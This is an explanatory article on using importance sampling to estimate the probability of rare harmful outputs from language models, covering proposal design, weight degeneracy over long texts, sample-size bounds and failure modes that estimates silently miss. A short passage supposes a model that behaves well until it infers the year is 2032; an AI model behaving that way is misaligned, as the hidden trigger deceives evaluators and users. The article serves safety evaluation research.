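# Why proposal distributions fail when sampling for rare language-model behaviors

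## How can sampling from a different distribution measure a rare behavior?

Importance sampling estimates a property of one probability distribution using samples from another. It is a classic way to study events too rare to wait for in an ordinary simulation, such as an insurance company's failure or a power grid blackout, and researchers have recently applied it to language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw from those probabilities picks the next one. The same prompt can therefore produce a million harmless answers and then a harmful one. Before a model is released, evaluators want to know how often it will produce harmful answers.

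Write y for one complete text and p(y) for its probability under the base distribution, the one evaluators care about. The event is the set of texts that count as the behavior, and Φ(y) equals 1 for a text in the event and 0 for any other. The unknown is the total probability of the event,

μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y),

with the sum running over all possible texts. A rule, a classifier or a judge (often another language model) supplies Φ, so the choice of judge is part of the definition of μ. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate without any change in the model, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out.

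Small values of μ matter because language models answer so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. That model produces one harmful output a day on average (the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%). By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and the journalist Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, has since reported growth to 1.2 billion weekly users. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per message means 2,500 occurrences a day, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ means two or three.

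Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a different reason for studying rare behaviors. An input that is extremely rare in testing can become common when circumstances change, especially when someone searches for it. Hilton's later talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025), imagined a model that behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. The probability of that inference might be tiny on today's documents, but it would rise over time.

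### What naive sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate a behavior's probability μ is to run the model n times, count the k runs in which the behavior occurs, and report k/n. The standard deviation of that estimate, divided by μ, is √((1−μ)/(nμ)), or about 1/√(nμ) when μ is small. A relative error of 10% requires nμ to reach 100, so we need enough samples to expect about 100 occurrences. If the probability is one in a million, that takes 100 million samples. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, calculates that a probability of 10⁻⁹ requires 10¹¹ samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the same figure for language models, where each sample requires a complete run of the model and a judgment of whether the behavior occurred.

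Most evaluators stop long before that, without seeing a single occurrence. Their result still puts an upper limit on μ, the behavior's true probability. The chance that n independent runs all miss is (1−μ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety reviewers use the same "rule of 3" when a side effect never appears in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

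If a model shows no failures in a million runs, its failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of models on mathematics problems, gives 5.3 in a million for the same result, which fits a two-sided 99% interval.) The upper limit is much higher for a benchmark of ordinary size. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and zero harms in 520 trials still allow a rate of 0.57%. A model that did harm once in a thousand trials on average would show no harm on AdvBench 59% of the time. Kaur calculates that zero harms on 520 prompts are 0.77 times as likely from a model that fails once in a thousand trials as from one that fails half as often, so the result hardly favors either. Even 100,000 independent trials without a failure, Kaur calculates, cannot halve the odds that a model has a given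 failure rate rather than half that rate, if the given rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

For probabilities below roughly 1/n, the method's estimate is nearly always zero, so it can barely distinguish one such probability from another. Wu and Hilton observe that the estimate is zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Red-teamers search for prompts or manipulations that make a rare failure common. A successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but not how often the ordinary model would produce it. Importance sampling also makes the failure common, but it tracks how much the probability of each sample changed, so that the original rate can be estimated.

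### Sampling from a proposal

The evaluator chooses a second distribution q, the proposal, under which the event is frequent. This might be the same model with its weights altered so that it misbehaves more readily. The evaluator draws N texts from q, asks the judge about each, and gives each text an importance weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y). A text that the proposal produces a hundred times too often counts for a hundredth. The estimate is the average

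μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ).

Everything in this formula is available. A language model reports the probability of each token it draws, so multiplying along the text gives p(y), and the same multiplication under the proposal gives q(y). The probability of any one text is easy to get. The hard part of μ is the sum over all the texts in the event, which nobody can list. (The weight is likewise a product, with one ratio per token, and for that reason it can become extreme in long texts.)

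The weighted average has the correct expected value because the q in the weight cancels the q in the sampling. The expected value of a single term is Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · Φ(y) = Σ p(y) Φ(y) = μ. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that estimates from many repetitions of the procedure average out to μ, though any single estimate may still be far from it.

The cancellation works only if q(y) is above zero wherever p(y)Φ(y) is above zero. Otherwise, part of the event is missing from the sum, however many samples are drawn. Angell and colleagues set the stronger requirement that the proposal can produce every text the base model can produce. Owen calls this a "safe harbour" because it works for any event.

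A toy case with five possible texts shows how this works. Texts A and B are harmless, and C, D and E make up the event and together have a base probability of 0.001. The table compares two proposals that each produce the event half the time.

| Text | In the event? | p | Lopsided q | Weight | Proportional q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.9000 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.40 | 2.25 |
| B | no | 0.0990 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
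| C | yes | 0.0006 | 0.10 | 0.0060 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| D | yes | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.0015 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| E | yes | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Suppose ten draws from the lopsided proposal produce A four times, B once, C once, D twice and E twice. A and B are harmless and contribute nothing. C, D and E contribute 0.006 + 2 × 0.0015 + 2 × 0.0005 = 0.010, and dividing by ten gives the correct probability, 0.001. This batch was lucky because each text appeared exactly as often as expected. Text C carries 60% of the event's true probability, but the proposal draws it only one time in ten, so about a third of all ten-draw batches contain no C and give an estimate that is too low.

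With the proportional proposal, every hit has the same weight, 0.002, so only the number of hits is random. Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 100,000 samples with naive sampling, 310 with the lopsided proposal and 100 with the proportional one. Even the lopsided proposal reduces the number of samples by a factor of more than 300, which explains the method's appeal. The two proposals produce the event equally often, so a high hit rate alone is weak evidence that a proposal is good.

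### The ideal proposal and why nobody can use it

The proportional proposal still wastes half its draws on harmless texts. Removing those leaves C with probability 0.6, D with 0.3 and E with 0.1. This is the base distribution conditioned on the event,

q*(y) = p(y) Φ(y) / μ,

and under it every text has the weight μ exactly. A single draw would give the answer with no error at all. Owen calls this choice "perfect, but unattainable", and the obstacle is visible in the formula, where μ stands in the denominator.

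A model could sample from q* token by token, without q* being written down, if it had the probability at every partial text that the continuation will end in the event. Yang and colleagues explain that this probability is an average over every possible next token, each of which needs its own average over the token after that, down to the end of the text. Even GPT-2 Small, an old model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. For the empty text, before the first token, the probability is μ itself. A cruder way to draw from q* is to run the base model until the event happens and keep that text, but this is the same as naive sampling and takes 1/μ runs per draw on average.

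Practical proposals are attempts to approximate q*. In his talk, Hilton describes the goal as raising the probability of all positive samples uniformly. He warns against concentrating on a tiny subset of them, because the neglected texts then carry enormous weights when they do occasionally appear, and an estimate from a batch without any of them can look more precise than it is.

### Which prompt arrives, and which answer comes out

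A failure in use depends on two random draws. A user sends one of many possible prompts, and the model then samples one of many possible outputs for it. An overall failure rate of one in a million could come from a model that always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, or from a model that fails one time in a million on every prompt. In the first case, anyone who finds a bad prompt can reproduce the failure at will. In the second, there is no bad prompt to find, and any prompt will eventually produce the failure if it is sent enough times.

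Studies differ in whether the prompt or the output is random. Wu and Hilton put all the randomness in the prompt. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so the prompt determines the output, and μ is the share of prompts that lead to one particular token. They draw each prompt's tokens independently from simple artificial distributions, so p has an exact value for every prompt. Yang and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues, hold the prompt fixed and study the outputs. Hilton remarked in his talk that the distinction makes little formal difference, since the model's random choices can be treated as extra random bits attached to the input. But it matters a good deal when designing a proposal. If the prompt is random, the evaluator has to find out which prompts are dangerous, whereas if the output is random, the evaluator has to find out how to disturb the model so that it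 fails more often but still in its usual ways.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much a test misses by taking only one output per prompt. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With so many samples, the result depends heavily on the classifier that judges the answers. If it mislabeled one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower share under the same classifier suggests that mislabeling was rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

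### Counting what the samples are worth

Since samples with unequal weights do not all contribute equally, the raw number N overstates how much information a batch holds. The usual correction is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent, equally weighted values whose average would have the same variance as the weighted average. If N independent values share a variance σ² and have fixed weights wᵢ, their weighted average has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². A plain average of n such values has variance σ²/n, so ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². The ESS ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to N, when the weights are equal. Owen cautions that the weights in importance sampling are not fixed, because they depend on the same draws as the values being averaged.

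The effective sample size also depends on which weights go into the formula. In the ten draws from the lopsided proposal above, the five hits have an effective sample size of 2.4, mostly because of the single C. All ten draws together have an effective sample size of 4.7, but that number depends almost entirely on A and B, which contribute nothing to the estimate. Yang and colleagues compute both versions while they train a proposal. They use the full-batch version while hits are scarce and switch to the hits-only version once at least a tenth of the samples are hits.

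Owen gives an example from project planning in which the effective sample size revealed a poor proposal. A software project consists of ten tasks with random durations and takes 18 days on average, and Owen wants to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. His first proposal made every task four times as long. The 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them held 43% of the total weight. He then stretched only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, and raised the number of samples to 200,000. The effective sample size rose to about 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of around 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with naive sampling. The second proposal worked because Owen could see from a chart of the ten tasks which ones cause the delay.

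## Why do the weights blow up as text gets longer?

Owen's software project had ten random durations, and a chart showed which of them mattered. An answer of 500 tokens comes from 500 random draws, each of which depends on all the tokens before it, and no such chart exists. Every draw also puts a factor into the importance weight. For a text of L generated tokens,

w(y) = [p(y₁) / q(y₁)] × [p(y₂ | y₁) / q(y₂ | y₁)] × … × [p(y_L | y₁…y_{L−1}) / q(y_L | y₁…y_{L−1})].

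Only generated tokens contribute factors to the weight. Yang and colleagues point out that lengthening a fixed prompt adds no factors, because neither model samples the prompt.

In a small example, the base model chooses between two words with equal probability at each step, and the proposal chooses the first word 65% of the time. Each first word multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.65, or 0.77, and each second word multiplies it by 0.5/0.35, or 1.43. Under the proposal this factor averages exactly 1, so the weight of a whole text averages 1 at any length. But the squared factor averages 0.65 × 0.77² + 0.35 × 1.43², which is about 1.1. Because the draws are independent, the averages multiply, so the squared weight of a text of L words averages 1.1 to the power L.

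The excess over 1 (here about 0.1) is the chi-square divergence between the two models at one step, χ² = Σ p²/q − 1. When the tokens are independent and every step has the same divergence,

average of w² under q = (1 + χ²)^L.

When the per-token chi-square is 0.1, the mean squared weight is about 2.6 for 10 tokens, about 13,800 for 100 and about 5 × 10²⁰ for 500. The variance of the weights is the mean squared weight minus 1.

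Most weights shrink as the text gets longer. A typical 100-token text from the proposal has a weight of about 0.01, and a typical 500-token text has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰. The average weight is still 1, so a few texts must have enormous weights. In the example, these are texts that contain the second word many times. More than half of the base model's 100-token texts contain it at least 50 times, but the proposal produces such a text only about once in 700 tries. At 500 tokens, more than half of the base model's texts contain it at least 250 times, but the proposal produces one only about once in 230 billion tries, so a sample of ordinary size will contain none.

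A similar calculation applies when tokens depend on each other, as they do in real text. The average squared weight after each step equals the average, over the texts so far, of the squared weight times (1 + χ²) for the next token. If χ² is at least 0.1 after every possible beginning, the average squared weight after L tokens is still at least 1.1^L. In Yang and colleagues' exact formula, each step's divergence counts in proportion to the squared weight of the text so far. A mismatch therefore increases the average most after a beginning that the proposal already produces too rarely.

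### How one sample takes over

Dividing N by the average squared weight gives a rough effective sample size, N/(1 + χ²), where χ² now refers to whole texts. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, derive this from the ESS formula by replacing the sample averages with their expected values. In the example, getting the worth of 100 equally weighted samples takes about 260 texts of 10 tokens, 1.4 million texts of 100 tokens or 5 × 10²² texts of 500 tokens. For 10,000 texts of 100 tokens, the formula gives 0.7, which is less than the minimum possible ESS of 1. The approximation has broken down because a batch of that size probably lacks the texts with the largest weights. (The ESS computed from the batch itself would look healthier for the same reason.)

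The logarithm of the weight is a sum of L terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of L. As the curve widens, the largest log weights move further apart. In a batch of 10,000 texts from the two-word example, the gap between the two largest log weights averages about 1.5 at 500 tokens, a factor of nearly 5 in the weights. At 5,000 tokens the gap is about 4.9, a factor of around 130, and the top sample will usually outweigh all the others combined.

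Statisticians first proved this collapse for particle filters, which weather forecasters use to combine simulations with observations. A particle filter weights simulated states of the atmosphere by how well each fits the new measurements. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) showed that the largest weight's share of the total tends to 1 as the system's dimension grows, even if the number of simulations also grows, as long as it grows more slowly than an exponential of the cube root of the dimension. The theorem covers a single update with independent, identically distributed components. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) completed the proof for Gaussian systems.

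Tokens are neither independent nor identically distributed, so the theorem does not apply directly to text. Because it describes a limit, it also gives no safe sample size for, say, a 300-token answer. The same mechanism still operates in text, since a text's log weight is also a sum of many random terms.

### How many samples are enough?

Variance can be a misleading way to judge an estimator for long texts, because a few enormous weights can dominate the variance even when they are so rare that almost every estimate is accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, instead asked how many samples it takes for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability. Their answer depends on a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

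For a rare event, the relevant distance runs from the ideal proposal q* (the base distribution conditioned on the event) to the actual proposal q:

D = KL(q* ‖ q) = Σ q*(y) log [q*(y) / q(y)].

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithm in this formula stays near its average D for most texts drawn from q*. A typical text from q* is then about exp(D) times rarer under the proposal, so it takes about exp(D) draws from the proposal to get as much of that kind of text as one draw from q* would give.

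The theorem has two halves. If N = exp(D + t), the average relative error of the estimate is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(log [q*/q] > D + t/2),

where the probability refers to texts drawn from q*. If N = exp(D − t), the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true value is at most

e^(−t/2) + Pr(log [q*/q] ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ).

With t = 10, the first term of the bound is 0.08 for a sample 22,000 times larger than exp(D) and 0.007 for one 22,000 times smaller. The second bound also shows that a sample that is far too small almost always produces an estimate that is too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants, so the theorem gives the rough size of the required sample but little guidance within a factor of ten or a hundred.

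We can check the theorem against naive sampling, where the proposal q is the base distribution. Then q*/q equals 1/μ for every text in the event, so its logarithm is constant, D = log(1/μ), and exp(D) = 1/μ. This matches the number of samples that naive sampling needs, apart from the factor of a hundred for a 10% error, because the theorem leaves out constants of that kind.

The change from failure to success, which Chatterjee and Diaconis call a cut-off, is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the "event" is every possible text, so that the estimate is the average weight and should equal 1. In the two-word example, D is then about 24 for 500 tokens, and the log weights of base texts have a standard deviation of about 7. The required sample is around 2 × 10¹⁰, give or take a factor of a thousand. Because D grows in proportion to the length and the standard deviation grows only with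 the square root of the length, the uncertainty shrinks from 29% of D at 500 tokens to 3% at 50,000.

The table compares this sample size with the one that the chi-square divergence suggests, for a per-token chi-square of 0.1.

| Generated tokens | exp(KL) | 1 + chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 11 | 117 |
| 100 | 117 | 13,800 |
| 500 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The KL figure is never larger than the χ² figure, because KL is at most log(1 + χ²). In this symmetrical example, it is the square root of the χ² figure. Both grow exponentially with length if the proposal drifts a little at every token, so using the KL figure only means that the text can be somewhat longer before the required sample becomes impractically large. At 100 tokens, though, the smaller sample is easy to draw, while the larger one takes some effort.

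The chi-square results concern a stricter requirement, that importance sampling work for every bounded quantity one might average. Sanz-Alonso and Wang review a theorem by Agapiou and colleagues about the version of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights. With this version, the worst-case mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N, so a sample much larger than 1 + χ² is always sufficient. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also prove that a sample of this order is necessary, but only under an assumption about the spread of the weights that they acknowledge may fail in high dimensions. In the two-word example, this assumption fails after about eight tokens. For long texts, then, chi-square gives a safe sample size that may be far larger than the evaluator needs.

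*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) discusses cases where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. One example is a target bell curve with variance 1 and a proposal bell curve with variance 0.5. The chi-square divergence is infinite because the proposal's tails are too thin, yet exp(KL) is only 1.17. By the bound of Chatterjee and Diaconis, 26,000 samples are enough for this pair to keep the average error of the mean weight below 0.15.

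Something similar can happen with text. Suppose both models have the same fixed chance of stopping after each token, and there is no limit on length. With a per-token chi-square of 0.1, the variance is infinite once texts average eleven tokens or more. At an average of 20 tokens, the variance is therefore infinite even though the KL divergence is still slightly below 1. A maximum length makes the variance finite, but it may still be extremely large. When the variance is infinite or this large, a standard error computed from the samples is unreliable, even if the estimate happens to be good.

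### Rare hits and uneven weights

So far the calculations have mostly covered all texts, but the estimate of μ uses only the weights of texts in the event. Let r be the proposal's hit rate, the probability that one of its texts is in the event, and let q_E be the proposal conditioned on a hit. Within the event, p = μq* and q = r q_E, so each weight is (μ/r) × (q*/q_E). Squaring this and averaging gives μ²[1 + χ²(q* ‖ q_E)]/r. After subtracting μ² and dividing by N, Yang and colleagues arrange the variance as

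Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²(q* ‖ q_E)/r].

The first term, (1 − r)/r, is the scarcity term, which comes from samples that miss the event. The other is the dispersion term, which comes from hits whose weights differ. In the previous section's five-text example, both proposals hit the event half the time, so the scarcity term is 1 for each. The dispersion term is 0 for the proportional proposal. The lopsided proposal has a within-event chi-square of 1.05, and dividing that by r = 1/2 gives a dispersion term of 2.1. The totals are 1 and 3.1, and dividing them by 0.1² gives the 100 and 310 samples required for a 10% error.

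The required sample size of Chatterjee and Diaconis splits in the same way, since exp(D) = (1/r) × exp(KL(q* ‖ q_E)). Naive sampling is the extreme case in which r = μ and the within-event divergence is zero. Raising r reduces the required sample size, but there is little left to gain once hits are common. When the dispersion is large, going from a hit rate of 50% to 100% with the same in-event distribution reduces the sample size by at most a factor of two. The increase due to dispersion has no such limit, and pushing the proposal further toward the event can easily make it larger.

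### When long texts are harmless

These formulas contain no term for length. Length matters only if the proposal drifts away from q* at many steps. Suppose the failure occurs if and only if the answer starts with a certain word, which has a probability of one in a million under the base model. A proposal can raise that word's probability to one half and leave every later choice unchanged. In a 500-token answer, 499 of the ratios then equal 1, so every hit has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The relative error is 10% after 100 samples, whatever the answer's length. If the proposal also changed the distribution of each of the other 499 tokens by a chi-square of 0.1, in ways unrelated to the failure, the average squared weight of the hits would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

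The failure need not occur at a known position either. If the event is a rare word appearing anywhere in L tokens, and the base model produces that word with a tiny probability ε at every step, the event's probability is about εL. A proposal that raises the word's probability to 1/L at each step and scales the other words down evenly produces it in about 63% of texts. The chi-square per token is about 1/L, so the factor over all L tokens, (1 + 1/L)^L, stays below 2.72 for any L. About 170 samples therefore give a 10% error whether the text has 50 tokens or 5,000.

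Raising the word's probability further makes the estimate worse. At 5/L, the hit rate is 99%, but reaching a 10% error takes about 2,900 samples. This is because the proposal often produces texts that contain the word four, five or six times, while nearly all of the event's real probability belongs to texts that contain it once. It is better to return to the base model as soon as the word appears, since any further change only adds noise to the weight. With the original setting of 1/L, this reduces the number of samples needed from 170 to about 72. The method requires knowing when the event has been settled, which is easy for a word but much harder when a judge has to read the whole answer.

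Yang and colleagues tested events of this kind. They retrained GPT-2 Small to produce a chosen token more often, then measured how many samples it took for 95% of the estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, they needed an average of about 349 samples at 10 generated tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,103 at 50, not counting training. Naive sampling needed around 80 or 90 million at each length. A steady per-token chi-square of 0.1 would have multiplied the average squared weight by 45 between 10 and 50 tokens, but these results show no sign of growth on that scale. Yang and colleagues suggest that the stability may come from a training penalty on the drift at each step. Fifty tokens is still short compared with the answers most evaluators care about.

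In physics-style simulations, where the randomness is continuous, importance sampling works even with thousands of random inputs. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied a noisy dynamical system driven by 4,000 random numbers. As they reduced the noise strength from 1 to 0.01, the probability of their event fell from about 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The classical proposal shifts the center of the random inputs to the most likely way of reaching the event. According to their analysis, its relative error grows as the noise strength to the power −1/4, so this hundredfold reduction should require only about ten times as many samples. A proposal that also matched the shape of the event's boundary needed only a bounded number of samples, however weak the noise. Li and colleagues found the same growth rates using either the variance or the KL divergence.

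So the number of random choices is a poor guide to difficulty. Sanz-Alonso and Wang similarly note that statistical problems with millions of parameters often have a much lower "intrinsic" dimension, because only some of the parameters matter. But the guarantees of Li and colleagues require a smooth event boundary and a single most likely route to the event. Text has no smooth boundary, since changing one token can turn a refusal into compliance, and a harmful answer can usually arise in many ways. In practice, nobody knows in advance which few choices have to change, and training a model to fail more often may change many others too.

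### When truncated sampling removes part of the event

Language models add a problem that bell curves do not have, because many systems sample from only part of the vocabulary and give every other token a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

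If an evaluator leaves such a setting on in the proposal, it can break the condition that q must be positive wherever the event has positive probability under the base model. Excluding a single token makes any text that needs it at that step impossible, and the loss compounds with length. If truncation removes 5% of the base model's probability at each step, the texts that remain possible after 100 tokens hold only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the base model's probability. Removing 0.1% per step still loses about 10%. A rare failure may also depend on the kind of improbable token that truncation removes.

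The right truncation setting depends on which distribution the evaluator wants to measure. If the deployed system truncates its token distribution, the base distribution p is the truncated and rescaled one. The proposal can still sample from the full vocabulary without bias, because any text the deployed system cannot produce gets a weight of zero. Truncating both models is risky because a retrained proposal ranks the tokens differently, so its truncated list can lack a token that is on the base model's list.

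The weights must use the rescaled probabilities as well. If the deployed system keeps 95% of the probability at each step, each token's probability must be divided by 0.95. Using the raw probabilities instead makes the weight of a 100-token text too small by a factor of about 170.

### Keeping some of the base distribution in the mix

A proposal can have full support and still give some texts far too little probability. An old safeguard is to mix several distributions into one proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis trace the idea to Hesterberg and describe Owen and Zhou's later combination of it with control variates, which are quantities with known averages that help cancel sampling noise. In a defensive mixture, one of the components is the base distribution itself, with a share a:

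q_mix(y) = a p(y) + (1 − a) q(y).

For each text, the evaluator chooses the base model with probability a and the proposal otherwise, then generates the entire text from the chosen model. The text's probability under this mixture, q_mix(y), is at least a times p(y), so its weight, p(y)/q_mix(y), cannot exceed 1/a. With a = 0.1, the limit is 10 for a text of any length. The average squared weight cannot exceed 10 either, whereas with the original proposal in the two-word example it reached 13,800 at 100 tokens. The evaluator has to use q_mix(y) in the weight whichever model produced the text. This requires no extra scoring of the proposal's samples, because the evaluator already computes p(y) and q(y) for them.

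Mixing the base model and the proposal at every token limits the weights much less than mixing them once for the whole text. If the base model's share of each next-token distribution is a, the ratio of base probability to blended probability is at most 1/a per token, so the weight of a text with L tokens can be as large as (1/a)^L. For a = 0.1 and 100 tokens, that limit is 10¹⁰⁰. In the two-word example, using 10% base model at every token reduces the average squared weight at 100 tokens from 13,800 to about 2,100, but at 500 tokens it is still above 10¹⁶. To guarantee a limit of 10 over 100 tokens, the blend would have to be 97.7% base model at every token, which leaves little room to make a rare event common.

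Even the whole-text mixture gives limited protection when the event is very rare. Its variance is guaranteed only to be no worse than that of naive sampling with aN samples. Suppose μ is one in a million and the original proposal covers only half of the event's probability, with the other half in a failure mode that it almost never produces. With a = 0.1, a batch of 10,000 texts has about a 0.05% chance of including a text from the missing half. If one appears, its weight of almost 10 is enough to push the estimate to about one in a thousand, a thousand times too high. In the other 99.95% of batches, the estimate is near half the true value, and the in-event weights can all look even.

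## How can an estimate miss most of the risk and still look precise?

The defensive mixture in the previous section could miss half of an event's probability while the in-event weights looked even, and a proposal can miss much more than that. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers and has two failure modes, with A accounting for 10% of the failures and B for the other 90%. An evaluator trains a proposal that produces a text from A in half of all samples and a text from B once in a million samples. Within each mode, the texts keep the same relative proportions as under the model. All other samples are harmless.

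Every text in A has a weight of 10⁻⁷/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, and every text in B has a weight of (9 × 10⁻⁷)/10⁻⁶, or 0.9, so one B text counts for as much as 4.5 million A texts. The proposal makes A five million times more common but leaves B at roughly its original rate, as happens to any mode that the training never touches.

The evaluator draws 1,000 samples. The chance that none of them comes from B is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. About 500 come from A, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value. With no B texts in the sample, the estimated standard error reflects only variation in the number of A texts and is about 3% of the estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.94 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.06 × 10⁻⁷. All the in-event weights are equal, so the in-event effective sample size equals the number of hits, which is its maximum.

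About one run in a thousand includes a B text. That text adds 0.9/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to 9 × 10⁻⁴, or 900 times the true value. The in-event effective sample size falls from about 500 to 1. An evaluator could easily mistake this run for a software error and discard it, along with the only evidence that mode B exists.

### Correct on average, wrong in every run

The average over many runs is still right:

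0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 9.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The estimator is unbiased because this average is correct, but nine tenths of the average comes from runs that an evaluator will probably never see. No single run of 1,000 samples gives an estimate near 10⁻⁶. Repeating the evaluation helps little, because there is a 99% chance that ten separate runs will all miss B and give estimates within a few percent of one another.

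The true standard error for 1,000 samples is about 28 times μ, the event's true probability. In the variance decomposition of the previous section, the scarcity term is 1 and the dispersion term is about 810,000, but the dispersion appears to be zero in a batch without B. An evaluator who saw only such a batch would conclude that 100 samples are enough for a 10% error. Reaching that error actually takes 81 million samples, not many fewer than the 100 million that naive sampling needs.

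Drawing more samples at first makes the wrong answer look more certain.

| Samples | Chance of missing B | Reported standard error if B is missed | Estimate if one B text appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.2% | 900 times too high |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 90 times too high |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.3% | 9 times too high |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 0.1% | about right |

A batch needs around a million samples to have a good chance of giving the right answer. At that size, naive sampling would also produce one failure on average.

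### Tilting toward one of two routes

Glasserman and Wang gave the classical warning about this in 1997. In their example, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) retell it in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, m independent random numbers each have an expected value of 0.5, and the event is that their average reaches 1.5 (the upper route) or falls to −1.5 (the lower route). The upper route's probability shrinks roughly as e^(−0.29m) and the lower route's as e^(−0.70m), so the upper route is far more likely when m is large.

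The standard proposal for such problems is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each value x by e^(sx) and rescales. With s = 0.618, the tilted numbers average 1.5, and samples often take the upper route. But a sample that takes the lower route has a weight of at least e^(1.56m), which is about six million for ten numbers. The chance of such a sample falls roughly as e^(−2.27m), too slowly to offset the squared weight, so the average squared weight grows roughly as e^(0.86m). As m grows, the estimator's variance goes to infinity even though the event's probability goes to zero, whereas the variance of naive sampling never exceeds 1/4 per sample.

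Glasserman and Wang addressed this by estimating each route with its own tilt and adding the results. The textbook generalization is a mixture with one component for every important route. Li and colleagues add that in high dimensions it is hard to verify that a single route dominates. If none does, a proposal shifted toward one route can have a higher variance than naive sampling.

### When a missed route does no harm

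Bai and colleagues think this advice is too cautious. They ran Glasserman and Wang's example with 10,000 samples and between 10 and 100 random numbers, and the one-route estimator performed about as well as the two-route one. For 30 or more numbers, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The lower route accounted for 0.8% of the event's probability with 10 numbers and about two parts in a million with 30. None of the ten million samples they drew from the one-route proposal landed in the lower route.

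So the variance was dominated by something that never happened in practice. Bai and colleagues attribute the excess caution to Chebyshev's inequality, which converts a variance into a sample size sufficient for any distribution. Like Chatterjee and Diaconis, they prefer to ask how likely an estimate from a realistic number of samples is to be close to the truth.

Their main theorem splits the event into a covered part and a remainder. Let μ₂ be the remainder's probability under the base distribution and h its probability under the proposal. Let V be the relative variance of one sample's estimate of the covered part. Then, except with probability ε, the relative error is at most

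√(V / (N(ε − Nh))) + μ₂/μ.

The first term is small if the proposal samples the covered part well and N samples are unlikely to hit the remainder. The less probability the proposal puts on the remainder, the less likely such a hit is. The second term is the share of the event that the estimate leaves out.

In the two-mode failure with N = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the first term is 0.14 and the second is 0.9. Their total, 1.04, is larger than the relative error of 1 that an evaluator would get by reporting zero without taking any samples. The variance is enormous both in this case and in Glasserman and Wang's, so we need the missed share, μ₂/μ, to distinguish the harmless omission from the serious one.

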